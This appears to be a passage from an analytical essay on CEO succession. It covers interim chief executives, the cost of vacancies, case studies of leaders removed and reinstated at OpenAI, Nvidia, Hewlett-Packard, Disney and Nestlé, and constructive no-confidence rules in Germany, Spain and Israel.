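Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July CEO Exits Fall; Rate of New Women CEOs Climb* (2026) counts 1,040 chief executive departures in the first seven months of 2026, 23% fewer than a year earlier.

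### Results while the interim is in charge

Ballinger and Marcel found that companies performed worse under an interim chief executive. The effect was weaker when the interim also chaired the board, which also affected the company's long-term survival. A chair probably has more standing with directors and investors than an acting chief executive drawn from finance, and so has less need to delay decisions. But a chair who stands to become interim has a personal interest in the vote to dismiss, as Hood did at Allegro.

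Some interim chief executives may put off anything expensive. Esade quotes one who "didn't want to stack the company with expensive talent" a few weeks before a permanent leader arrived. Senior managers may also leave during the interim period or compete for the job.

All such comparisons are hard to interpret because companies in trouble are more likely to appoint interims. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, shareholders lost 42% in the three years before departures that looked like dismissals, and gained about 8% before those that looked voluntary. Interims mostly followed the apparent dismissals, and a company that has lost so much value would probably struggle for a while under any chief executive.

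Mooney, Semadeni and Kesner (2017) examined 375 successions in *The Selection of an Interim CEO* and found that boards tended to choose an interim when they had forced out a chief executive and had no heir apparent, or when the chief executive had served only a short time. In He and Zhu's data, forced exits were 28 percentage points more common before interim appointments than before direct ones, and the person appointed was 35 points less likely to have been an heir apparent. These gaps are probably somewhat overstated, because He and Zhu took their interims from all listed companies outside finance but their direct successions from a database of mostly larger companies, which tend to have more deputies.

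*Appointing an Interim CEO* (2018), by the investment firm PanAgora, reports that directors who appoint interims have served for less time and hold fewer seats on other boards than directors who do not. Boards with more connections also find a permanent successor sooner. PanAgora regards short board tenure in these cases as a governance failure, but tenure may be short simply because directors leave companies that are in turmoil.

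To compare similar cases, Intintoli, Zhang and Davidson separated forced departures from voluntary ones. According to a summary in strategy+business, they found almost no evidence of poor performance under interim chief executives appointed after forced departures. After voluntary departures, companies with interims had weaker operating results but no worse share returns. Much of the harm that Ballinger and Marcel found may therefore come from the trouble that led to the appointment.

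This evidence is a problem for the readiness explanation because it suggests that boards can usually dismiss a chief executive without a permanent successor and do the company little further harm. But it covers only boards that went ahead with the dismissal. Directors who expected a vacancy to be ruinous would have kept their chief executive. An interim may therefore do little harm on average at companies that used one, and might have done serious harm at companies whose boards held back.

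### Whether the extra time leads to a better choice

Boards usually defend an interim appointment by saying they need time to find the right person. Langan and Deuschel (2025), in *Interim CEO Successions*, tested this by comparing permanent chief executives who took over after an interim period with those who took over directly. The successions took place between 2002 and 2016 at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, mid-sized and small listed American companies.

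On the whole, companies did worse under leaders who followed an interim chief executive. The gap was smaller where directors found it harder to obtain and use the information they needed to choose well. One would expect this if an interim period disrupts the company but gives the board time to learn. A board facing a hard choice learns enough to offset some of the disruption, while a board that already knows its candidates learns little from another six months.

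An unprepared board can therefore use an interim period to learn some of what it could have learned about candidates before the dismissal, but by then the vacancy is already hurting the company.

Selection could explain the overall gap, because a troubled company may stay troubled for years after the interim leaves. It is less clear why selection would explain the smaller gap at companies where the choice was hard. Their problems would have to be milder, or their results so erratic that a real gap is difficult to detect. The second explanation is plausible, because performance may also be harder to measure at these companies.

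### Caretakers, candidates and flattering accounts

The interim who avoided expensive hires may not be typical of interims appointed after a dismissal. In *Caretakers or Change Agents?*, Cheng and Morales-Solis (2026) studied 5,144 successions, of which 1,467 followed a dismissal for poor performance. After such dismissals, interims made significantly more strategic changes than permanent chief executives did.

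Cheng and Morales-Solis compared companies that looked equally likely to appoint an interim, but they could not match them on things that only the directors knew. A company that is running out of cash, for example, may have to sell a division whoever is in charge, and may also struggle to find anyone who wants the permanent job. The study also measured how much interims changed, which is weak evidence of whether the changes worked. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that nothing can improve until a permanent successor arrives.

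Some interims work hard because they want to keep the post. According to He and Zhu, some boards want to try out a chief executive in this way. Andrew McKenna, a former chairman of McDonald's whom Esade quotes, disliked interim appointments because they are "like buying something on trial". Of the 413 interims He and Zhu studied between 1992 and 2014, 136, or 33%, got the permanent job. During the interim period, their companies' risk-adjusted share returns were about 10 percentage points higher than those of companies that passed over their interims.

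Such promotions may be rarer at large companies now. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) counts 140 people who became chief executive for the first time in 2025, only four of whom had first served as interim chief of the same company. The expected number would be about nine if a fifth of successions used an interim and a third of interims got the job permanently.

A short trial makes it hard to tell whether an interim is able or lucky. Good results might reflect a healthy company rather than a good interim, so He and Zhu isolated the part of performance that came from the industry as a whole. Interims were still more likely to be promoted when that part was strong. He and Zhu take this as support for the trial theory, but interims do not control their industry's performance, so the result suggests that boards reward luck as well as ability.

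Interims can also make results look better than they are. In *Passing probation* (2015), Chen, Luo, Tang and Tong found that interims manipulated reported earnings considerably more than permanent successors did, and that this improved the interims' chances of promotion, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. According to PanAgora, good governance weakened the link between manipulation and promotion. A board with capable auditors and directors who question the figures is therefore better able to try out an interim, but a board that has just been surprised by its last chief executive's failure may lack these safeguards.

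Appointing someone who does not want the permanent job would remove this temptation, but that person may do the job less well. Zhao, Guan and Wu (2024), in *"Timely help" or "one disaster after another"*, found that interims harmed performance less when they were potential successors than when they were only there for the transition. They recommend choosing transitional interims for their ability and overseeing them closely. However, weaker companies may be more likely to end up with caretakers, because good candidates avoid those companies.

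A failed trial can leave the company with fewer candidates than before. In He and Zhu's data, interims who had been senior managers and who held less power in the company were more likely to leave within a year of being passed over, unless they were close to retirement. When such an interim leaves, the board has a new, untested chief executive and has lost the only other person in the company who has done the job.

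### What a delay costs

A board can leave the permanent post open for months while an interim or the outgoing chief executive runs the company. Directors who fear this delay may be overestimating its harm. Rivolta (2018), in *Worth the wait?*, found that after unplanned departures, companies that took longer to appoint a successor performed better on average. However, delay was associated with worse performance at companies with volatile share prices and at those whose chief executive another employer had hired away. The effect of delay was particularly important at companies without a succession plan.

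The average does not prove that waiting helps, because good performance may cause the delay. A board can search longer when its company is running smoothly than when it faces a crisis. Limiting the study to unplanned departures only partly solves this problem, because boards still decide how long to take.

*Lame Duck CEOs* (2018), a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also describes good results during delays. It covers 1,739 changes of chief executive at S&P 1500 companies between 2005 and 2014. In 31% of them, a lame-duck chief executive was in charge during a protracted succession. The shares of these companies earned about 11% a year more than their exposure to common sources of risk would predict.

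High returns show that a company did better than investors had expected, so if investors overreact to news that a company has no successor, the shares will recover later even if the delay did some harm. Evidence about lame-duck chief executives also applies poorly to dismissals, since a board that has fired someone for bad results will seldom want that person to stay on while it searches.

Deaths in office offer a better comparison because a chief executive's death usually has little to do with the company's performance. *Good and bad CEOs* (2026) uses them for this reason to measure how much individual leaders matter. Behn and colleagues, in *Deaths of CEOs* (2006), found that companies that took longer to name a successor performed worse afterwards, the opposite of Rivolta's average result.

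A board does not choose when a chief executive dies, but it still affects how long the search for a successor takes. Companies with an heir apparent can fill the post at once, and the slow ones are disproportionately those that never prepared. Their directors may have neglected other things too, so even after a death, part of the apparent harm from delay may be due to a careless board.

Time to find a successor seems more clearly useful before a chief executive leaves than afterwards. *Does Lead Time in CEO Succession Matter?* (Rivolta, 2018) compared planned retirements with departures due to death or illness between 1999 and 2008. Retirements gave companies more notice and disrupted them less, and longer notice was associated with better share returns. Companies that are doing well are probably more likely to have orderly retirements, which would exaggerate the benefit of notice. Directors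 planning a dismissal can have some of the same time to prepare, but only if they can approach candidates without the chief executive finding out.

These studies do not support a general rule that every month without a permanent leader is expensive. This matters because the unprepared board in the worked example kept its chief executive only because of the vacancy loss of 30. If the loss had been below 10, the board would have gained by dismissing the chief executive. Directors who overestimate the cost of a vacancy will therefore keep leaders they should replace, even if they are trying to serve shareholders.

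### Why the next dismissal is harder

An interim appointment also affects how the board later treats the permanent successor. New chief executives are normally much more likely to leave early when results are poor. Langan (2026), in *Are boards reluctant to remove poorly performing successors to interim CEOs?*, found that permanent chief executives who had followed an interim were considerably less likely to leave early for poor performance than those who had followed a permanent leader.

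Directors might hesitate to dismiss a new chief executive because another change so soon could damage the company more than a mediocre leader would. Or they might be protecting their own reputations, since a dismissal would mean admitting that a long search had ended in the wrong choice. Either motive would make them reluctant, so Langan looked for a case in which the two motives would lead directors to act differently.

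The test uses the number of shares that directors own. Directors with large holdings lose money when the company does badly, so a large holding should make them readier to remove a poor performer if they are mainly worried about embarrassment, but more cautious if they believe that another change would hurt the company. Langan found that they were more cautious, and concluded that boards hold back mainly out of concern for the company.

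The shareholder votes that von Meyerinck and colleagues studied fit this conclusion, since early dismissals did directors' reputations little harm.

Share ownership is an imperfect test, however, because directors with large holdings are often founders or long-serving board members. They may have had more say in choosing the new leader and may feel more loyal to that person, so they could be cautious for personal reasons unrelated to the value of their shares.

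Langan also found that a company's market performance tended to decline after a successor to an interim left early, which suggests that the directors' fears may be justified. But if boards are reluctant to dismiss a chief executive, they will do so only in the worst cases, and those companies might have declined anyway.

Directors may also wait because they cannot yet judge the new chief executive. After a dismissal and several months under an interim, bad results are weaker evidence than usual against the person now in charge, who may still be dealing with postponed decisions and missing staff. A board that wanted only to judge fairly would therefore wait longer. Directors' share ownership cannot be used to tell whether they are waiting for this reason or because they fear another disruption, since directors with more money at stake have more reason to avoid both misjudging the chief executive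 and disrupting the company again.

The shortage of candidates may also be worse the second time. An interim chief executive the board passed over may have left, and outsiders may be wary of a company that has had three leaders in two years. Langan's result could therefore partly reflect the same lack of successors that led to the interim appointment.

Replacing one chief executive without preparation can weaken a board's power to replace the next. In the worked example, an unprepared board that replaces its chief executive has a 60% chance of ending up with someone worth only $80 million a year. Suppose this happens and the board, still unprepared, again looks five years ahead. Keeping the new leader is worth $400 million. If another vacancy costs $30 million, like the first, dismissal is worth $430 million and the board should act. But if customers and staff have lost patience and a second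 vacancy would cost more than $60 million, dismissal is worth less than $400 million, so the board keeps a chief executive who is worse than the one it dismissed.

Some boards keep replacing their chief executives. Esade cites Yahoo, which had five in three years, as an example of the turmoil that other directors hope to avoid. A new chief executive who follows an interim can see that the board hopes to avoid such turmoil too, and has less reason to take an early warning seriously. To make dismissal a credible threat again, the board would need to start preparing another successor almost as soon as the new leader arrives, when its directors have just finished one search and are least inclined to begin another.

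## Five removals compared, from OpenAI to Nvidia

Five cases show in detail what happens in the days after a leader leaves, when a board finds out whether its replacement can hold the post: OpenAI in 2023, Nvidia in 2026, Hewlett-Packard in 2010 and 2011, Disney in 2022 and Nestlé in 2025. Averages across hundreds of companies hide this detail. The comparison covers who was ready to take over, how soon the board named a successor, whether that person kept the post, and what else could explain the outcome.

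Five chosen cases cannot prove that unreadiness keeps leaders in office. The leader left in all five, at least for a few days, but the readiness explanation is mainly about boards that never act, which rarely make the news. The cases also cannot show how common any outcome is, since most companies change leaders without a revolt or a recall, and OpenAI and Nvidia are famous partly because their leaders came back. Several of the cases began with a leader's conduct rather than poor results, which left the board little choice about timing. But a single case can show that an explanation is possible, or refute a claim that something always happens.

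### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had an unusual board. Its directors ran a non-profit that controlled the business, so they answered to the non-profit's mission rather than to shareholders. Four of the six directors voted to remove Sam Altman: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

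The board secured an emergency successor only on the evening of 16 November, when it asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to take over as interim chief executive and she agreed. The directors announced the change the next day, said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and began a search for a permanent leader. Brockman resigned within hours.

Murati had agreed to do a job temporarily, a much smaller commitment than defending the decision. In an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit that went to trial in 2026, Sutskever said that many of the screenshots in his memo to the directors about Altman's conduct had come from Murati. So she had helped make the case against Altman, but by Sunday 19 November she was working to bring him back.

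The directors were already looking for leaders outside OpenAI. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday they discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, in which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI. He did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, who raised practical obstacles, and the idea went no further. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as more favourable, Toner most of all. Reporters at the time gave a slightly different account, in which the board offered Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both Altman's job and a merger, and he declined both. They also reported that two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, had turned down the job.

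The day after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board considered handing the company to a competitor, which shows that it had no long-term successor. Late on Sunday it appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as a second interim chief executive. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. The board agreed to Altman's return on Tuesday night, and of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

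The lack of a ready successor is part of the explanation. Each interim CEO lasted about two days, and nobody could tell staff who would be running the company in a month. But other factors could have produced the same result. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and many of them would have lost a great deal of money if the company had collapsed. The directors also gave staff very little explanation beyond the phrase about candour. They had kept the plan almost entirely to themselves because, Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview, they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he heard about it. Allegro's directors gave Klaassen no notice for much the same reason, but they had settled on Hood before they voted.

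### Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia is the main supplier of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Jensen Huang co-founded it and had been its only chief executive for 33 years when he left on 12 November 2026. Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect, and the board later said that it had unanimously accepted his resignation. Kim (2026), in *Jensen Huang Resigns. Who Should Replace Him to Keep Nvidia Successful?*, wrote that the board "moved quickly to oust him". That may fairly describe the pressure on Huang, but the board's formal act was to accept a resignation. Researchers could classify his exit as either a retirement or a forced departure, because he was 63 and Parrino's method treats most exits after 60 as retirements unless the press reports that the board forced the person out.

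The trouble began with reports of an affair between Huang and a Chinese businesswoman whom American intelligence agencies suspected of spying. The Justice Department said that it had reached no conclusion about her. Huang admitted on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and three days later the New York Times reported another affair, with a subordinate.

Nvidia made Colette Kress interim chief executive while keeping her as finance chief, and said it would consider internal and external candidates for the permanent post. The board also appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, a director since 1993. Until then, as the analyst Nick Patience pointed out, Nvidia had only a lead independent director, and the chief executive set the board's agendas. That probably made it hard for directors to schedule a discussion of his replacement.

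On 17 November Huang announced that he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. Within hours, Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Condon and Chan (2026) report in *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO despite pressure* that Jones wanted a permanent leader as soon as possible but would not rush the choice. According to Dina (2026) in *‘We’ve got this’*, Jones said Huang had resigned because his behaviour had gone against the company's code of conduct, standards and cultural norms.

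Six days later the board unanimously reinstated Huang. Nvidia said that the directors, after a series of meetings, were satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead, and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had left them confident that his return posed no risk to national security. The board did not mention the code of conduct, which was the only reason it had given for his departure. It reinstated him before the independent directors had finished their investigation, which is to continue with him back in charge.

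President Trump took credit for the decision. He had spoken to Huang the day before, and he told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). He would not say whether he had joined the board's meeting.

The board's two unanimous votes may have concealed disagreement. Dina cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that three directors were pushing for Huang's return when Jones ruled it out. If the report is right, the board's refusal had less support than it appeared to, and fewer directors had to change their minds. Those three may have kept quiet to avoid the penalty for dissent that Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu describe.

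### What Nvidia's share price shows

Nvidia's shares had reached a record $239.24 in October. On the day Huang resigned, they fell as much as 14% at the open but closed down 4.3% at $166.19, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). On 17 November the company reported excellent results and refused to take Huang back, and the shares rose about 5% in after-hours trading. The next day they lost an early gain, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026).

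Nvidia's shares had their worst day on 20 November, when they fell 14%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) links the fall to reports that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting. Three other large chip companies lost more than 10% that day. When Nvidia announced Huang's return the following Monday, its shares opened 33% higher, at $165.57. They closed up 31.5%, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) calls it the shares' biggest daily percentage gain since May 2003.

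The opening price and the size of the rise imply that Nvidia's shares stood at roughly $125 before the announcement and $164 at the end of the day, which is about where they had been when Huang resigned. About half of the loss in between came on the day of the accounting reports, which would have been bad news under any chief executive. The rise therefore doesn't show that Huang is worth $1 trillion to Nvidia, or that no successor could have been good enough.

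The share price reactions to the two announcements also imply very different values for Huang. Nvidia lost roughly $180 billion in market value on the day he resigned, less than a fifth of what it gained on his return. The shares had been falling for days before he resigned, so investors may have partly expected it, in which case the first figure is too low. The second is probably too high, because investors also learned on his return that the administration would vouch for him. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, which mattered a great deal to a company under investigation over exports to China. Other chip companies' shares also rose, including Micron's by about 19%, although Micron was not changing its chief executive.

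The results of 17 November also do not show how well Nvidia could do without its founder, though some commentators took them that way. Revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion, but the quarter ended on 25 October, when Huang was still in charge. Kress's own contribution was the forecast, which raised expected growth for the next financial year from 70% to 75%. She also had to reassure customers and suppliers. Eleven days are too few to judge her, but Reuters' *‘Business as usual’* (2026) reports that she stumbled at first on her call with investors and then gained confidence.

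### What Nvidia had prepared

It is unknown whether Nvidia had an emergency plan. For *Nvidia had no succession plan when Jensen Huang quit*, Tully (2026) interviewed three unnamed former chief executives of large companies. One believed that the board had improvised, and asked why a technology company would turn to "a financial person". The choice of Kress, the finance chief, is weak evidence of improvisation, because emergency plans often name finance chiefs. It is better evidence that the board had no permanent successor, since Kress had apparently never run a business unit.

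It is even clearer that Nvidia had no long-term successor ready. The board opened a search on the day Huang resigned. Around 60 people had reported directly to him, so staff and investors saw no obvious second-in-command, and the board had little chance to see anyone run a large part of the company. Kim thought Nvidia had many able executives and named two plausible successors, Ian Buck, who runs its data-centre computing business, and Rene Haas, a former Nvidia executive who leads the chip designer Arm. Kim also wrote that the board already had a short list. That would have shortened the search, but a board with a successor ready would have named that person on 12 November.

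Some of what Huang did would have been hard for anyone to take over. Patience described him as Nvidia's chief strategist, its dealmaker and its main channel to Washington and Beijing. Shleifer and Vishny's model covers relationships like these, which lose their value to the company when the manager leaves. Huang's relationships also worked directly against the board, because he was close to the president.

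Nvidia's board had not prepared for a succession, even though it had the votes to remove Huang. He held only 3.5% of the shares, each with one vote, so he could not have outvoted other shareholders as some technology founders can. In Marketplace's *Nvidia did not have a succession plan. Why?* (2026), Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor, suggests that directors come to see a founder who is still chief executive as someone who "can't be touched". Jill Fisch, a law professor, adds that planning means letting other executives take responsibility, which the chief executive may not want to share. Nvidia's success probably mattered too. Its value had risen by more than $5 trillion in four years, and in Geelen and Hajda's model a board watches possible successors less closely when its chief executive is doing well.

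### Critics and defenders of Huang's return

Many governance experts were scathing. Peter Cohan of Babson College argued that the board had endangered the company, because Huang had now seen "that he can do anything he wants". A chief executive who has resigned over his conduct and returned within two weeks has little reason to believe the board's next threat to dismiss him. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also quotes Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins, who thinks shareholders should demand a new board. Experts who spoke to CBS News for *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* thought the reversal had damaged the directors' credibility.

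The board's defenders point to what the company stood to lose. Jones said that reinstatement was in the interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers. Employees, investors and well-known figures such as Elon Musk had called for it, and Glen Smith, an investment manager, said that it removed a source of uncertainty for investors. Huang also returned to a company with more checks on him. It now has a separate chair and a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls, and it is searching for a chief compliance officer. These checks may help catch future misconduct, but they don't give the directors a successor to appoint if they want to remove him.

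Critics also blame the directors' long service. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School would limit directors to eight years, and five of Nvidia's ten have served longer, three of them since 1993. Long service may explain why the board never prepared a successor, but not why it reversed its decision, because the same ten people refused Huang on 17 November and took him back on the 23rd. Between those dates, the shares fell further and the president intervened more forcefully.

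A permanent successor might have made a difference. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Interim CEO as Trump Suggests Cook for Huang’s Job* (2026) reports that just after the resignation, Trump was urging Nvidia to appoint Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman. He apparently regarded Huang's departure as settled and the post as open. It was four days before he said that he would not mind if Huang came back. If the board had already filled the post, Trump would have had to ask it to dismiss someone, which is harder to request and to grant. But he could still have asked if he wanted Huang back badly enough, and Nvidia needs the government's permission to export its chips.

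### Hewlett-Packard, Disney and Nestlé

Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker, in August 2010 after an investigation into his relationship with a contractor. The board found inaccurate expense reports and breaches of the company's standards of conduct. The finance chief, Cathie Lesjak, became interim chief executive and ruled herself out for the permanent job. Eight weeks later the board chose Léo Apotheker, an outsider who had run the German software company SAP for only a short time. James Stewart later reported in the New York Times that most of the directors had voted for Apotheker without meeting him.

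Apotheker started at Hewlett-Packard in November 2010 and lasted less than 11 months. In August 2011 the company said it might dispose of its personal-computer business and would pay more than $10 billion for Autonomy, a British software company. The shares fell by about a fifth in a day. In September the board dismissed him and appointed Meg Whitman, the former head of eBay, who had been a director since January.

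A board with a director available to take over therefore acted within weeks of the crisis, as Allegro's had. But Whitman was one of five directors who joined in January 2011, when four others left. Many of the directors who dismissed Apotheker had not chosen him, so they had less reason to fear embarrassment. The dismissal fits the unwillingness explanation at least as well as the readiness one.

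Disney's board had years to prepare for Bob Iger's departure but prepared badly. Iger postponed his retirement several times. Thomas Staggs, who seemed likely to succeed him, left in 2016 when it became clear that the board would not promise him the job. In 2020 Iger handed over to Bob Chapek, who ran the theme parks. Kevin Mayer, another candidate, left soon afterwards. The board renewed Chapek's contract in June 2022. That November, after poor results and complaints from senior executives, it dismissed him on a Sunday evening and recalled Iger the same day.

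As a former chief executive, Iger was about as ready as anyone can be, and both staff and investors welcomed him. Disney's shares rose about 6% the day after his return was announced. But he was 71 and agreed to stay for only two years and help find a successor. He stayed for more than three, until Josh D'Amaro took over in March 2026. Recalling Iger let the board dismiss Chapek at once, but it still had to find a long-term successor to Iger, as it had before appointing Chapek.

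At Nestlé, the Swiss food company, the board dismissed Laurent Freixe on 1 September 2025 over an undisclosed romantic relationship with a subordinate. The same day, it named Philipp Navratil, head of its Nespresso coffee business, as his permanent successor. An earlier internal inquiry had not confirmed the relationship, but a second one, with outside lawyers, did, so the directors had some time to consider a successor. They also had recent experience, because they had replaced Mark Schneider with Freixe just as abruptly a year earlier.

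Navratil took charge of Nestlé without any visible revolt. In October he announced 16,000 job cuts, a step an interim chief executive might have hesitated to take, and the shares rose by about 8%. He was still chief executive when the company reported its annual results in February 2026.

### How the outcomes line up

The table lists each change of leader, with the two at Hewlett-Packard shown separately.

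| Company | Who took over first | Time until the board settled on a permanent leader | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Technology chief, then an outsider, both as interims | Four days, by reinstating Altman | Most of the directors who had dismissed him left |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Finance chief, as interim | Eleven days, by reinstating Huang | The investigation continued |
| Hewlett-Packard, 2010 | Finance chief, as interim | Eight weeks | The board dismissed the new leader within a year |
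| Hewlett-Packard, 2011 | A serving director | Same day | Whitman stayed for more than six years |
| Disney, 2022 | A former chief executive | Same day | Iger stayed longer than planned |
| Nestlé, 2025 | Head of a division | Same day | Navratil remained in post into 2026 |

The old leader returned in two cases, both where the board had only an interim successor, and never where the board named a permanent successor at once. This looks like good evidence that succession readiness helps keep a removed leader from returning. The contrast between Nestlé and Nvidia makes the evidence look stronger, because both boards cited their code of conduct in response to a leader's relationships.

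The two leaders who returned were the only founders among the six. Freixe had run Nestlé for a year, and hardly anyone would have resigned or signed a petition for him. Founders attract loyalty, and their boards may also be less likely to prepare a successor. If so, having a founder in charge causes both the lack of a ready successor and the pressure to reinstate, and the two would occur together even if a ready successor made no difference. Other cases show that neither an unready successor nor being a founder is enough to bring a leader back. Hurd did not return to Hewlett-Packard, although it had only an interim replacement. Klaassen, a founder, sued to get his post back and lost.

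The first Hewlett-Packard succession also shows that speed is a poor measure of readiness. The board filled the post in eight weeks, less than the 90 days that respondents in the Stanford survey expected, but it chose badly and had to pay for another change. In the worked example, such a board would have reduced its vacancy loss without improving its chance of finding the better successor.

### Whether staff will accept the successor

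At OpenAI, a prepared successor might have failed as well. Murati was a credible candidate who knew the company, had senior colleagues' respect and had her own doubts about Altman. In their letter, the employees asked for the directors to leave and Altman to return. They did not complain about Murati or ask for a better replacement. Even a candidate whom the board had trained for five years could not have met either of their demands.

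Most OpenAI employees, however, signed the letter only after the board had failed to explain itself and had appointed its second interim chief executive in three days. A successor who had known the reasons for the dismissal in advance, agreed with them and been willing to defend them might have kept the senior team together over the first weekend, and fewer employees might then have signed. Nobody can tell from one case whether such a successor would have made this difference.

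To be ready for a succession, a board needs a capable successor who can start immediately and whom the staff will accept, because a successor who cannot keep the staff has not really filled the post. Sutskever testified that he had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. The directors had found someone to take over but had badly misjudged how the staff would react.

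In the worked example, the fully prepared board gains 30 by dismissing its chief executive. If a staff revolt would cost the company 200, a 15% chance of one wipes out that gain, however good the successor is. All the board's preparation raised the value of dismissal from 430 to 480, the same gain as reducing the chance of a revolt by 25 percentage points.

The danger depends partly on whether staff can act together. An employee who threatens to resign alone has little influence and a lot to lose. Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's employees one place to go, with Altman there to lead them, so each could believe that the others would leave too. At Nvidia, current and former staff signed a petition for Huang, but the main pressure on the board came from investors and the president, not from the threat of mass departures. A successor may therefore need acceptance from outside the company as well,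 especially where customers, lenders or a government can seriously harm it.

Staff acceptance of a successor can also make it easier for a board to dismiss a leader. Disney's senior executives had lost confidence in Chapek and were glad to have Iger back, so dismissing Chapek probably reduced the risk of losing them. This effect depends on how staff compare the two people, so a board that looks only at the successor's abilities will overlook how staff see the current leader.

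Directors can't easily learn the staff's opinion in advance, because anyone they consult might warn the leader. OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret and learned the staff's opinion from the letter. Boards can avoid some of this difficulty by preparing long before they consider a dismissal. If a deputy has run large parts of the company for several years, the directors will already know, without having to ask, whether people follow that person willingly.

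## Rules and public bodies that keep a replacement ready in government and rail

Companies leave succession readiness largely to their directors, who can neglect it, but the law requires it in some public institutions. Germany's parliament cannot remove a chancellor without electing a successor, and the British government has to keep passenger trains running when a private operator fails. Monarchies and dictatorships, some of which name the next ruler in advance, provide evidence on whether a known successor endangers the current ruler.

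### Removing a chancellor by electing another

Under Article 67 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament) can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with the votes of a majority of all its members. The federal president must then dismiss the old chancellor and appoint the new one. This procedure is called a constructive vote of no confidence. In an ordinary vote of no confidence, members can bring down a government without agreeing on a replacement.

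West Germany adopted the constructive rule in 1949. Its founders remembered the Weimar Republic, the democracy that Hitler destroyed, in which parties with nothing else in common could combine against a government. The rule prevents a vacancy, but it can also protect a leader whom most members want to remove. Suppose 45 of 100 members support the leader, while 30 on the left and 25 on the right do not. An ordinary vote would remove the leader by 55 to 45. Under the constructive rule, the leader stays unless left and right agree on a candidate, which they won't do if each would rather keep the leader than elect the other's choice.

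By April 1972, defections had cost Chancellor Willy Brandt's coalition its majority, and the opposition leader, Rainer Barzel, stood against him. Barzel needed 249 votes and got 247 in a secret ballot. East German intelligence was later found to have paid at least one opposition member to withhold his vote. The next day, a budget vote ended in a tie, so Brandt could not govern properly either. In September he deliberately lost a confidence vote to trigger an election, and his coalition won 271 of the 496 seats. The rule may have protected a leader whom voters wanted to keep.

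The only successful vote against a German chancellor came on 1 October 1982. The Free Democrats, the smaller party in Helmut Schmidt's coalition, had fallen out with his Social Democrats over economic policy and agreed to support Helmut Kohl, the opposition leader. Kohl won 256 votes, seven more than he needed. He took office the same day, and his ministers followed three days later. Kohl already led a large party and had a coalition partner, so the Bundestag only had to confirm a replacement that the parties had already prepared.

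Spain has a similar rule, but a successor can satisfy it without having enough support to govern for long. In June 2018, after a court found that Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy's party had profited from a corruption scheme, parliament replaced him with the Socialist Pedro Sánchez by 180 votes to 169. Sánchez's party held fewer than a quarter of the seats, and several of the parties that supported him mainly wanted Rajoy out and did not all support what he did next. Parliament rejected his budget the following February, and he had to call an election.

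The other five motions that Spanish parties brought between 1980 and 2023 failed. Some had no chance of passing, but the debate lets a party show voters an alternative leader. Felipe González lost his motion in 1980 and became prime minister after the election two years later.

Israel's version requires much more preparation. According to The Times of Israel's *How constructive no-confidence votes could lead to government’s replacement*, a party must submit the new government's policy guidelines, its membership and each minister's post. The prospective prime minister signs the document, and all the proposed ministers must consent. Few company boards prepare as thoroughly, and many do not ask their candidates whether they want the top job.

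### Whether the rule makes governments last longer

Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson argue in *Government Termination and Government Stability* that requiring both an absolute majority and an agreed alternative should make governments more stable. Just (2015), in *Constructive Motion of No Confidence as a Tool for Parliamentary Control*, also treats the rule as a way to strengthen governments, and describes an unfinished Czech attempt to adopt it in 2012. But according to Hazan, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, research has not clearly shown whether the rule reduces the number of governments that lose no-confidence votes or makes governments last longer.

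The effect is hard to measure because few countries use the rule, and they differ in other ways that matter. Germany, for example, also keeps most parties with less than 5% of the vote out of parliament, which makes stable majorities easier to form. Countries may also adopt the rule because their governments keep falling, in which case a simple comparison would make it look useless or even harmful.

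Governments also fall in ways the rule doesn't cover, which weakens the protection it gives a leader. Israel adopted its strict version in 2014 and then held five elections between 2019 and 2022. Its parliament can vote to dissolve itself, so members who agree only that the government should go don't have to agree on a successor.

### How Britain prepared to take over a railway

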